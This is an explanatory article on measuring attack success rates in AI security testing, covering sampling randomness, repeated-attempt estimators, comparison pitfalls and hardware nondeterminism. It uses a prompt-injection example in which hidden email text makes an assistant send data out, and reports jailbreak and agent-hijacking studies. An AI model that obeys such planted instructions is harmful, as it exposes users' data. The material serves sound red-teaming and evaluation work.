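# Statistical reliability of attack success measurements in AI security testing

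## Why the same attack can succeed in one test and fail in the next

AI security testing, often called red teaming, is the search for inputs that make an AI system do something its operator has forbidden, such as leaking private data or running a hostile program. Testers usually report the result as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of tries that worked. The ASR is an estimate from a limited number of tries, not a fixed property of the system. The same attack, sent word for word to an unchanged system, can work at one time and fail at another, and two competent testers can measure different rates without either making a mistake.

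Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant, built on a language model, that summarises incoming mail and can send messages. An outsider sends an employee an email with a hidden instruction to send data to an outside address. The model receives the company's instructions and the email as one run of text, and sometimes follows the outsider's instruction. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection or agent hijacking. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attributes it to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (October 2026) describes real phishing messages that carry hidden instructions for AI assistants.

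The assessor, the person or team running the security test, sets the assistant up in a sandbox, a closed environment from which no real data can escape. The target is the model together with its system prompt (the company's standing instructions), tools, filters and settings. The attack has a goal, here getting data sent to an outside address, and a wording, the exact text of the hidden instruction. Different wordings can serve the same goal. Each attempt runs the attack once in a fresh session, so nothing carries over from earlier attempts. A judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, then decides whether the attempt succeeded. If the assistant sends the data in 6 of 40 attempts with one wording, the attack success rate over attempts is 15%. Some publications use the same name for the share of goals achieved, so readers need to know a rate's unit to interpret it.

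### How a model draws its output

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model calculates again from the longer text. The software usually picks at random, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the more probable tokens. The software can instead take the most probable token every time, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, calls greedy decoding.

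*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through one step with a toy vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the model assigns raw scores of 2.0 to "cat", 1.0 to "ball" and 0.1 to "car". Raising the constant e to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. "Cat" is therefore the most likely next word, but about one run in three continues with one of the other words. The runs then diverge, because the model calculates every later token from text that includes the word already drawn.

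Whether a model refuses can depend on such a draw. If its reply to a forbidden request happens to open with an apology, the model will probably go on to refuse, whereas it will probably comply if the reply opens with a heading for the requested instructions. The same applies to the email assistant, because a model uses a tool by writing a command as tokens in a set format, which the surrounding software then runs. The draws may lead to a plain summary of the email in one attempt and, early or late, to the command that sends the data in another.

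Every possible output therefore has some probability, and the chance that an attempt succeeds is the sum of the probabilities of all outputs that count as a success. That sum has too many terms to calculate directly. Even the three-word toy vocabulary allows 59,049 different texts of ten tokens, and real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens or more. An assessor can instead estimate the chance of success by running the attack repeatedly and counting how often it succeeds.

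Identical requests can get different results in practice. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open-weight models on 876 harmful requests, running each request 20 times per model and changing only the temperature and the seed (the number that starts the random generator). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different verdicts (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) across the 20 runs. One request for harmful instructions produced 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones. Some of the variation came from the temperature changes and some from the model that judged the responses, but 13% to 24% of requests still got different verdicts when the temperature was held at 1.0 and only the seed changed. The requests used no attack technique and the models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for large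 commercial systems.

Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to the assessor's in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*. They generated 384 distinct attacks on a simulated application and ran each one 50 times verbatim, without chat history. Success rates clustered near zero, with a second group of attacks at higher rates. They point out that a single try doesn't reliably distinguish the two groups, because a weak attack occasionally succeeds and a strong one occasionally fails. The exact rates are hard to generalise because the same 2024 model, GPT-4o, wrote the attacks, acted as the target and judged the results. The design is still the right one for showing that each attack has its own probability of success, which a single run estimates poorly.

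### The chance of seeing at least one success

Call that probability p. It belongs to one wording used against one target under fixed conditions, and each attempt is then like a toss of a weighted coin that lands on "success" with probability p. An attempt fails with probability 1 - p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no influence on the next, the probability that all n of them fail is (1 - p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

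1 - (1 - p)^n

If the probability p that an attack succeeds on each attempt is 0.2, the chance of five failures in five attempts is 0.8^5, or 0.328. About a third of assessors who try the same wording five times on the same target will therefore see no success, and some of them will presumably report that the attack does not work. Another 41% will see one success and report the correct rate of 20%. The remaining 26% will see two or more and report 40% or higher.

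| Success probability of one attempt | At least one success in 5 attempts | In 10 attempts | In 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 33.1% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 87.1% |
| 15% | 55.6% | 80.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 67.2% | 89.3% | over 99.9% |

An attack that works once in a hundred attempts (the top row) will be missed by two out of three assessors who run it 40 times, but an attacker who can send thousands of emails will almost certainly get it through. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to a published attack method that collected 392 responses for each request. If p is only 0.01, the chance of at least one success in 392 draws is 98%.

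The average wait for a first success is 1/p attempts, or between six and seven for an attack with p = 0.15. Larsen estimated this wait for the 454 pairings of a request and a model in which at least one of the 20 answers had fully complied, and found a median of 2 queries. This median excludes the other 3,050 or so pairings, in which no answer fully complied.

The assessor has to run the test so that the assumption of independent attempts holds. Starting each attempt from a fresh session removes much of the dependence between them, but earlier attempts would still affect later ones if the assistant kept a memory between sessions or a filter blocked a sender after the first suspicious message.

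The formula also requires the p of a particular attack, not an average over many attacks. If one wording never works and another works 40% of the time, their average is 20%, and putting 0.2 into the formula predicts a 67% chance of success within five attempts. The true chance is 0% for the first wording, because repetition helps only when p is above zero, and 92% for the second, for an average of 46%.

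Published results show this kind of gap. When CAISI tried to hijack an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, five malicious tasks had an average success rate of 57% on a single try. If every case had that rate, 25 tries would almost certainly have succeeded in all of them. The average after 25 tries was 80%, so some cases must have had rates far below 57%. More recent models show the same pattern at lower levels. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that injection attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a success rate of 3.1% on one attempt and 20.0% within 15. Applied to 3.1%, the formula would predict about 38% within 15. Unequal success probabilities are the most likely explanation, since they lower the success rate over repeated attempts below what the formula predicts.

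### Existence, frequency and comparison

A report on the email assistant might claim that a hidden instruction can make it leak data, that this happens in about 15% of attempts, or that the assistant leaks more often than a competitor's product or less often since the last update. Each claim needs different evidence, and much confusion about attack success rates comes from treating evidence for one as proof of another.

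One verified success is enough to show that the failure can happen. For the email assistant, verification means checking the sandbox's records to confirm that the data went to the outside address, rather than relying on a judge's label alone. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of red teaming as a kind of "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism because it was never meant to measure anything. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants in a public competition made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models and found at least one successful attack against each one. But no number of failed attempts proves that a failure cannot happen, and five failed attempts hardly even suggest it.

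A claim about how often an attack succeeds should report the number of attempts, including failures, the number of successes, and the test conditions. An assessor who tries 40 wordings once each and reports only the one that worked has shown that a leak is possible but has learned almost nothing about how often that wording causes one. Even with a complete count, the measured rate is only an estimate of the true success rate, p. An attack that succeeds in 6 of 40 runs could easily succeed in 4 or 8 of the next 40. A measured rate therefore needs a confidence interval, a range that expresses how far the estimate may lie from p.

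Comparing two success rates takes more attempts than measuring one, because the uncertainty in both rates adds to the uncertainty in the difference. Suppose the company adds a filter to the email assistant, runs the old attack five times and sees no leak. If the attack succeeded 15% of the time before, there would be a 44% chance of seeing no leak even if the filter did nothing. Large samples do not remove the problem when the difference is small. Anthropic tested Opus 5 without extended thinking on computer-use tasks, where the model operates a graphical interface, and measured a success rate of 0.39% with no safeguards and 0.43% with an extra layer of protection. The difference was one additional success in 2,800 attempts, which Anthropic treats as indistinguishable from noise.

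Comparing attack success requires counts, but counts alone are not enough. Chouldechova and colleagues give the medical analogy of comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, which would be unfair no matter how many patients were studied. Comparing attack success rates is unfair in the same way when one tester allows a single attempt per goal and another allows fifty. The CAISI post reports that the 13 models in its competition differed sharply in how many successful attacks participants found. That finding depends on the count of successes per model, since knowing only that every model failed at least once would not show how they differed.

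A measured success rate can change from one test to the next for several reasons. Random token sampling can change it even when everything else stays the same. The arithmetic on the provider's servers can also vary slightly between runs, so even a fixed seed or greedy decoding may not reproduce an output. A small change in the attack's wording can change p itself. The judge can mislabel an attempt, or two judges can apply different standards to the same attempt. The provider can also replace the model without changing the product name, so that the assessor unknowingly tests a different target.

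## Choosing what the success rate counts

The email assistant leaked data in 6 of 40 attempts, a one-attempt rate of 15%. This rate estimates the chance that a single malicious email causes a leak, so it suits the case of an employee who receives one such email. It is a poor guide to the risk for a company that the same attacker can email every day, and a worse guide to whether the attacker could rely on a leak happening when it mattered. The assessor should decide which of these situations the rate should describe before running the test, because the same 40 results can yield 15%, 85% or 0.2% depending on the choice.

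### One exposure, a persistent attacker and a dependable exploit

The one-attempt rate is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, and it applies to a single exposure. The any-of-k rate is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It applies when an attacker can keep trying and loses little by failing. The all-of-k rate is the probability that all k attempts succeed, which matters when an attacker needs the exploit to work reliably. For example, an attacker might have to extract a file in three parts, using a separate email for each, and gain nothing from having only two parts.

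For one wording with a known success probability p and independent attempts, the any-of-k rate follows the earlier formula, 1 - (1 - p)^k, and the all-of-k rate is p^k. If p is 15%, an attacker who can send ten emails has an 80% chance of succeeding at least once, while an attacker who needs three successes out of three has about a 1 in 300 chance. A report could therefore accurately describe the same attack as likely to work or close to useless, depending on which rate it uses.

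The value of k is part of the definition, and an any-of-k rate published without it can't be interpreted. A larger k raises the any-of-k rate and lowers the all-of-k rate whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1. The assessor can usually justify a choice of k by pointing to the target's circumstances. If the company's mail gateway blocks a sender after ten suspicious messages, ten is a reasonable k for an attacker with one address, though not for an attacker with hundreds of addresses.

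### Estimating the rates from a set of attempts

In practice the assessor doesn't know p and has only a count, c successes in n attempts. The obvious method is to put c/n into the formulas in place of p. This gives the right answer for the one-attempt rate but is systematically off for the other two. A better method uses the attempts themselves. Any k of the n attempts form a fair sample of what k attempts would produce, so the assessor can ask what share of all possible groups of k contains at least one success. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the estimates are:

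any-of-k: 1 - C(n-c, k) / C(n, k)

all-of-k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

In the any-of-k formula, C(n-c, k) counts the groups made up entirely of failures, while C(c, k) in the all-of-k formula counts those made up entirely of successes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, credit the any-of-k version to a 2021 paper on code generation, whose researchers wanted to estimate the chance that at least one of several generated programs would run correctly.

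If 2 of 20 attempts succeed and k is 10, there are 184,756 ways to choose ten attempts from the 20, and 43,758 of them contain no success. The any-of-10 estimate is therefore 1 - 0.237, or 76%. The 0.237 can also be calculated as 10/20 × 9/19, the probability that both successes are among the ten attempts not chosen. Putting the observed 10% into the simple formula would give 65%.

Neither figure is necessarily close to the truth in a single test, but the two methods differ in their average over many tests. Suppose the true p is 10%, so that the true any-of-10 rate is 65%, and many assessors each run 20 attempts. About 12% of them will see no success and estimate 0% by either method. Another 27% will see one success and get 50% from the counting method, and the 29% who see two will get 76%. Over all possible counts, the counting method's estimates average exactly 65%. The simple formula's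 estimates average only 57%, because the any-of-k curve flattens as it approaches 100%, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating p lowers it. For the all-of-k rate, the simple formula's estimates are too high on average.

For the email assistant, the counting method gives an any-of-10 rate of 85% and an all-of-3 rate of 0.2%. The method needs at least k attempts, so 40 attempts can't produce an any-of-100 estimate. When k equals n, it can only return 0% or 100%, because there is only one group to count. The all-of-k estimate is also zero whenever the test produced fewer than k successes, so if n was small, a zero is weak evidence that an exploit is unreliable.

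### Why an average rate does not settle the any-of-k rate

These estimates apply to a single wording with a single success probability p. An average success rate over many wordings or goals doesn't determine the any-of-k rate, because the probabilities being averaged may be very unequal.

Two large collections of wordings can have the same average success rate of 10% in different ways. In the first, every wording succeeds in 10% of attempts. In the second, one wording in ten always succeeds and the rest never do.

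| Rate | Every wording succeeds 10% of the time | One wording in ten always succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with a random wording | 10% | 10% |
| Any of 10 attempts, repeating one random wording | 65% | 10% |
| All of 10 attempts, repeating one random wording | about 1 in 10 billion | 10% |
| Any of 10 attempts, each with a different random wording | 65% | 65% |

An attacker who sends the same email ten times does far better against the first target than the second, but one who sends ten different emails does equally well against both. The second target is arguably in more trouble, though, because once an attacker finds a wording that works, it works every time.

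The two collections are the extremes. Suppose each wording has its own fixed p and attempts are independent. If a tester picks a wording at random and repeats it, the any-of-k rate is at least the average one-attempt rate and at most what the formula gives with that average as p. The CAISI and Anthropic results both lie between these limits. For example, CAISI's averages of 57% on one try and 80% after 25 would arise if a fifth of the cases could never succeed and the others succeeded 71% of the time on each try, although many other mixtures also fit. Readers can't calculate the rates for more attempts from the one-attempt rate, which is a good reason for developers to publish the rate at several numbers of attempts, as Anthropic did.

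What the success rate counts also affects the arithmetic. Suppose ten wordings get 20 attempts each, and one succeeds every time while the others never do. Pooling the results gives 20 successes in 200 attempts, for which the any-of-10 formula gives 66%. Applying the formula to each wording separately and averaging the results gives 10%, which is correct for an attacker who picks one wording and repeats it.

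Freenor and colleagues built their study around this per-attack rate. They repeated each attack 50 times, which showed how widely the 384 per-attack rates spread around their average. The average itself estimates the same quantity as trying each attack once would. They link the value of knowing the spread to the attacker's limited number of attempts. Each repetition of an old attack uses up an attempt that could have gone to a new one, and the best balance between the two depends on how the success probabilities are distributed.

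They also ran a comparison that suggests repeated runs do provide extra information. An optimiser revised the attack generator after seeing pairs of similar attacks with different outcomes. The outcomes were success rates over repeated runs in one version and single-try results in the other. The version with repeated runs produced a generator with a higher average success rate. The comparison used the same model in every role, and a vendor of red-teaming software funded the study, so the size of the improvement deserves less weight than its direction.

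### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

The counting method covers only the number of attempts actually run, but real attackers may make more. Feng and colleagues propose SABER (scaling-aware best-of-N estimation of risk), which uses a much smaller test to predict the share of goals an attacker would achieve at least once in N attempts. It does this by modelling how success probabilities vary across goals. Each attempt repeats the whole process, including generating the attack text and judging the result, so p is the probability of success for a goal under a given attack method, not for one particular wording.

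The assessor runs the same number of attempts, say 100, on every goal and counts the successes for each. The assessor then assumes that the goals' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, alpha and beta. When alpha is below 1, the curve rises steeply as the probability approaches zero, meaning that many goals are rarely achieved but not quite impossible. A standard fitting procedure then finds the alpha and beta that make the observed counts most probable.

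Fitting the curve to counts rather than measured percentages matters for the goals with no successes. A goal with a true success probability of 0.5% has a 61% chance of showing no success in 100 attempts. A method that treats the observed 0% as the true rate will predict that attacks on this goal never succeed, even though the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is above 99%. SABER instead treats a count of zero as evidence of a low but unknown probability.

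The prediction follows from averaging (1 - p)^N, the chance of N straight failures, over the fitted curve. For large N, this average shrinks in proportion to N^(-alpha). An assessor who knows what share of goals survived the first n attempts can scale that share down:

predicted any-of-N rate = 1 - (share of goals unbroken after n attempts) × (n/N)^alpha

One of the fitted combinations has an average one-attempt success rate of about 15%, the same as the email assistant's. It pairs OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini with an attack that randomly changes the spelling and capitalisation of a request, and its fitted alpha is 0.37. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts therefore multiplies the share of goals not yet achieved by 0.1^0.37, or 0.43. If a quarter of the goals remained after 100 attempts, about 11% would remain after 1,000, for a predicted success rate of 89%. If all goals had shared the average rate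 of 15%, the attack would have achieved practically all of them within the first 100 attempts.

To test SABER, the researchers collected 10,000 attempts for each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, in every combination of three attack methods, two target models and two judges. They then used only 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. The 12 predictions missed the measured rates by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points when each request's observed percentage was put into the simple formula. The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25, but the 12 results in its main table average 1.66. For the random-changes attack just described, the measured rate was 92.6%, the SABER prediction 89.4% and the simple prediction 77.2%.

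The average makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is, because in half the combinations the measured rate at 1,000 attempts was above 97%, which left little room for error. In the other six, SABER missed by an average of 2.5 points and at worst by 6, still far better than the simple formula's 17. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, so in a security assessment they would understate the risk.

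Rearranging the formula gives the number of attempts an attacker needs to break a chosen share of the goals. In three examples with a 95% target, SABER used data from 200 attempts per request to predict that 466, 382 and 197 attempts would be needed. The measured values were 484, 320 and 223. Some readers may find the number of attempts a more natural way to express the risk than a percentage at an arbitrary k.

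Such a prediction is reliable only if several assumptions hold. Attempts on each goal have to be independent and have a constant success probability, which isn't the case if the target blocks users after repeated attacks. The success probabilities also have to roughly follow a beta distribution across goals. In the paper's statistical checks, nine of the 12 combinations passed, one was marginal and two failed. The paper attributes the poor fits to borderline results or to an excess of goals that almost never or almost always succeeded. The basic model also implies that every goal will be achieved eventually, because a beta distribution gives no weight to a probability of exactly zero. If a filter blocks some goals completely, the predicted rate will keep climbing towards 100% while the true rate levels off. The paper describes an extension with a separate share of unbreakable goals, but the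 assessor would have to estimate that share too, and can't tell from a hundred failures whether a goal is impossible or just very hard.

SABER also needs many goals. Its error grew from 1.7 to 2.9 points when the number of requests was cut from 159 to 40, and it can't help an assessor who has a single goal and a single wording, as in the email example. The fitted numbers describe one set of goals under one attack, target and judge, so they don't apply to other products. The evidence comes from one text-only test set and two models that are well behind the current frontier. It seems reasonable to use the method for planning, or to warn that a low one-attempt rate may grow with more attempts, but a report should label a predicted rate as a prediction and show it beside the rate measured at the largest k run.

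### When two rates can be compared

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison of two success rates is meaningful if two conditions hold. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the quantities the rates estimate. The second, measurement validity, is that each reported rate is a sound measurement of its quantity.

Their main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which introduced an attack that varies a model's text-generation settings. The paper reported a success rate of 0.89 for the new attack on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, against 0.31 for an established attack, and concluded that the new one was more effective. For each request, the researchers testing the new attack collected eight responses at each of 49 settings, used a scoring model to pick the most promising of the 392, and counted a success if the judge accepted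 that response. The established attack optimised its text over 500 steps but then got only one response per request.

So 0.89 is close to an any-of-392 rate and 0.31 is a one-attempt rate. If every request had the same success probability on each response, a one-attempt rate of just 0.56% would give an any-of-392 rate of 0.89. Comparing the two reported numbers therefore doesn't show whether the new attack is better than the old one, though it may well be. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would judge 392 of the 500 intermediate texts of the established attack and count a request as broken if any of them worked.

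Repetition alone can account for much of an attack's apparent strength. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attack methods, counting an attack as successful if any of about 50 tries succeeded, but they gave the baseline, the plain request with no attack, only one try. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a high temperature, and got at least one success for 83% of them. The original study had reported 31% for the plain requests on that model, 88% for the best attack and less than 60% for most of the others. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, because the two experiments used different judges. Still, anyone who claims that an attack works should show that it beats plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

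The same term can refer to different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one paper used "Top-1" success rate for the share of goals achieved by at least one of the available attacks, while another used it for the success rate of the single best attack across all goals. Suppose one attack achieves goals 1 to 4 out of ten and a second achieves goals 5 to 7. The success rate is 70% under the first definition and 40% under the second. If the assessor uses the same results to pick the best attack and measure its success rate, the 40% will tend to be too high, because that attack probably came out best partly by luck. Testing the chosen attack on new goals, or at least in new attempts, avoids this.

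Measurement validity can fail even when the definitions match. Two common causes are a judge that makes different mistakes on different targets and a set of goals that doesn't represent what the rate is meant to measure. For example, Chu and colleagues used ten requests to cover prohibited political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked these requests against OpenAI's usage policy and found that compliance would clearly break the policy for one, was borderline for seven and was acceptable for two. A high success rate on these requests is therefore weak evidence of unsafe behaviour. Similarly, a target with attack success rates of 40% on fraud and 20% on privacy isn't necessarily weaker on fraud, because the fraud requests may have been easier to get through.

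These conditions mean that comparing the email assistant with a competitor's product requires the same goal, the same k, the same rule for combining attempts and a judge that works equally well on both. Most mismatches can't be corrected after the test unless the assessor has kept the result of every attempt. A reader with that record can recalculate a one-attempt rate as an any-of-10 rate, which isn't possible from a published percentage alone.

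### An adaptive search is one trial

The formulas so far assume that attempts don't influence each other. Many attackers, human and automated, instead revise each attempt based on the results of earlier ones. The tenth attempt then has a different success probability from the first, so there is no common p to estimate. Reshuffling the attempts into groups of k also makes no sense, because the later attempts couldn't have happened without the earlier ones.

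The repeatable unit is the whole search. The assessor starts each search from nothing, lets it run up to a fixed budget, and records one success or failure at the end. Twenty searches on twenty goals give 20 results, even if they involved 4,000 queries to the target. The success rate depends on the budget, as an any-of-k rate depends on k, so the budget has to be reported with the result. It should cover everything that helps the attacker, such as the number of queries, the feedback after each one and any practice on the target beforehand.

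*Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) follows this pattern closely. Wu and Lim tested Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that chooses an action from a fixed list instead of writing text, and reports a probability for each action. In 510 test cases, they planted malicious instructions in the data that Jev read. For each case, an automated search tried the initial text and then 24 revisions, keeping a revision if it raised the reported probability of the attacker's chosen action. The search roughly doubled the highest probability reached, from an average of 0.043 to 0.084.

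They counted successes only after the search. They froze the best text for each case, made five fresh calls with it, and counted the case as a success if Jev chose the attacker's action in at least three. By this measure, the success rate rose from 1.8% before the search to 3.5% after it. The fresh calls matter because a search selects for luck as well as quality. If an assessor tries 25 wordings twice each, and every one has a true success rate of 15%, there is a 43% chance that at least one will work both times. That wording would appear to work 100% of the time, but five new attempts would very likely show that it doesn't.

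### How recent reports present their rates

Several publications from 2026 report two success rates because no single rate is suitable for every question. Wu and Lim ran an experiment without any search, making five calls with the same planted text for each of 510 cases. Jev chose the attacker's action in 51 of the 2,550 calls, a pooled rate of 2.0%. They also counted a case as successful if Jev chose that action in at least three of its five calls, which gave 11 successful cases, or 2.2%.

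The two percentages are almost the same, but the counts behind them together show that Jev was fairly easy to mislead in a few cases and very hard to mislead in nearly all the others. Neither percentage alone would have shown this. The 11 cases had at least three successes each, so they account for at least 33 of the 51 successful calls. If every case had had a 2% success probability, the expected number of cases with three or more successes in five would have been 0.04. The any-of-5 rate must lie between 2.2% and 5.7%, because at most 18 successful calls remain and they can have come from at most 18 other cases. The formula with a uniform 2% would have predicted 9.6%.

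The three-in-five rule gives a rate between the any-of-5 and all-of-5 rates. It mainly counts attacks that work most of the time. A wording that succeeds in 80% of attempts has a 94% chance of passing, while one with the email assistant's 15% success rate has less than a 3% chance. A majority count is therefore a reasonable way to identify dependable attacks, but it is poor evidence that a system is safe from a persistent attacker.

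Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies the company's first open-weight model, reports both an attempt rate and a break rate. Reflection commissioned the testing firm Gray Swan to attack the model with Shade, an automated attacker that makes up to 200 attempts on each scenario. The attempt rate is the share of individual attempts that produced a harmful response. The break rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. Attempts rarely succeeded in any area. Fewer than half of the biological and chemical weapons scenarios broke, but most scenarios broke in the other areas, which included cyberattacks and indirect prompt injection.

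A reader who saw only the attempt rate could easily conclude that the model was safe against all of these. According to the report, Shade explores many unproductive paths by design, which lowers the attempt rate without making the model harder to break. Stopping each search at its first success can also affect the attempt rate, because scenarios that are harder to break then receive more attempts and count for more. Suppose a search breaks one scenario on the second attempt but fails to break another in 200 attempts. The attempt rate is 1 in 202, or 0.5%, and the break rate is 50%.

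Shade's attempts also differ from those for the email assistant. Each is a message to the model, and several can belong to the same conversation, so the break rate describes a persistent attacker who can build on earlier replies. It is best read as the result of one search per scenario, with up to 200 messages per search.

Elsewhere in the same report, Reflection gives a much lower figure for prompt injection. Beam carried out the attacker's instruction in 3.1% of 949 test episodes based on AgentDojo, a public test of AI agents, and in 0.3% when its standing instructions included a short warning about such attacks. Each episode contained one fixed message, the same for every model tested. The 3.1% is therefore the success rate of a single attempt with one attack template, averaged over many tasks, and Reflection says it doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt. The scenarios also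 differed from Shade's, which accounts for some of the gap between this figure and Shade's break rate. But a buyer who asked how often prompt injection succeeds against Beam could truthfully be told either that it succeeds 3.1% of the time or that it succeeds in most scenarios.

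## Setting the temperature and controlling other randomness

An attack's one-attempt rate depends on the target's settings as well as the attack's wording. If the assessor tests the email assistant at one temperature and the company runs it at another, the measured 15% may not apply to the system employees use. The server's arithmetic, anything left over from earlier attempts and the process that generates the attack can also change the results. The assessor can remove some of this variation but can only record the rest.

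### How temperature changes the probabilities

Before the software turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, it divides each score by the temperature T. If z_i is the score of token i, then:

probability of token i = e^(z_i / T) / (sum of e^(z_j / T) over all tokens j)

Suppose the email assistant has read the malicious email and is about to write its first token. Only three tokens are plausible. One begins an ordinary summary, one begins a warning to the employee, and one begins the command that sends the data.

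| First token begins | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary | 3 | 86.7% | 66.5% |
| A warning | 2 | 11.7% | 24.5% |
| The command that sends the data | 1 | 1.6% | 9.0% |

Doubling the temperature makes the leak more than five times as likely. But if another wording gave the command the highest score and the summary the lowest, the same change would cut the chance of a leak from 86.7% to 66.5%. A higher temperature moves probability from the most likely token to less likely ones, so its effect on an attack depends on whether the harmful token is the most likely one or a less likely one.

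At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software switches to greedy decoding and takes the top-scoring token. With the scores in the table, the assistant would never leak, and with the second wording it would always leak. A test at temperature 0 can therefore miss an attack that works 9% of the time at temperature 1, or make an attack that works two times out of three seem to work every time.

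Two other settings interact with temperature. Top-k limits the draw to the k most probable tokens, and top-p limits it to the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With top-p at 0.95, the command can still be drawn at T = 1, because the other two tokens have a combined probability of only 91%. At T = 0.5 their combined probability is 98%, so the software excludes the command and the leak can't happen at this step. An assessor who copies the temperature but not top-p can still be testing a different target.

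### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output

Greedy decoding makes no random draw, but its output often still varies from run to run. This happens because computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240.

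Thinking Machines Lab's September 2025 post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, explains why the order changes between identical requests. It argues that, when a model generates text, the change does not come from the parallel cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finishing in an unpredictable order, as is commonly thought. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time, and a server that receives the same set of requests again will return the same outputs.

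A server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. Other users' traffic therefore changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding, but their text doesn't leak into the answer.

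These differences are tiny and usually have no effect, but when two tokens are nearly tied for first place, rounding can determine which one is chosen. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different word in each run, and each run continued from different text.

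To see how often this happens, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to an open-weight Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The requests produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers shared their first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the team replaced the kernels with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

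The fix slows generation. On a smaller model with 8 billion parameters, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix, and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that the fix also works only within one type of GPU. It proposes ReproFuse, a method that restricts the arithmetic to standardised operations so that different GPU types give identical results. Assessors can use such tools when they run an open-weight model themselves, but they have no control over the kernels of a hosted service.

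### How much the hardware can matter

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of hardware in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025). They ran four open-weight models with greedy decoding on maths and coding problems. Each model ran in 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They repeated this with three number formats. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits per number, but BF16 keeps fewer digits. FP32 uses 32 bits and keeps far more digits than either.

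The effect was largest for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. On a set of 30 competition maths problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. The length of its answers to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens in BF16. The accuracy of the two models without long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on the same problems. Longer outputs have more chances for a near-tie, and the reasoning models' top two tokens were often very close in probability.

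The 9-point figure overstates the variation to expect on larger tests. On a 30-problem test, nine points is fewer than three problems, and on a set of 500 the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point in either 16-bit format. These tests also measured maths accuracy rather than attack success. But an AI agent that reasons at length before using a tool resembles the models that varied most, so an assessor shouldn't assume that a result from greedy decoding on one machine will recur on another.

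Larsen's study of harmful requests, introduced earlier, gives a better idea of how often a change in text changes the verdict. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B's responses varied across the five seeds for 26.6% of the 876 requests, and the verdict changed for 5.1%. Qwen 2.5 7B's responses varied for 82.4% of requests, but the verdict changed for only 9.2%.

### Flip rates rise with temperature

Larsen calls a change of verdict between runs a flip. The 20 runs per request covered five seeds at each of four temperatures. Averaged over the models, 7.8% of requests had at least one flip across the five seeds at temperature 0, and 19.4% did at temperature 1.

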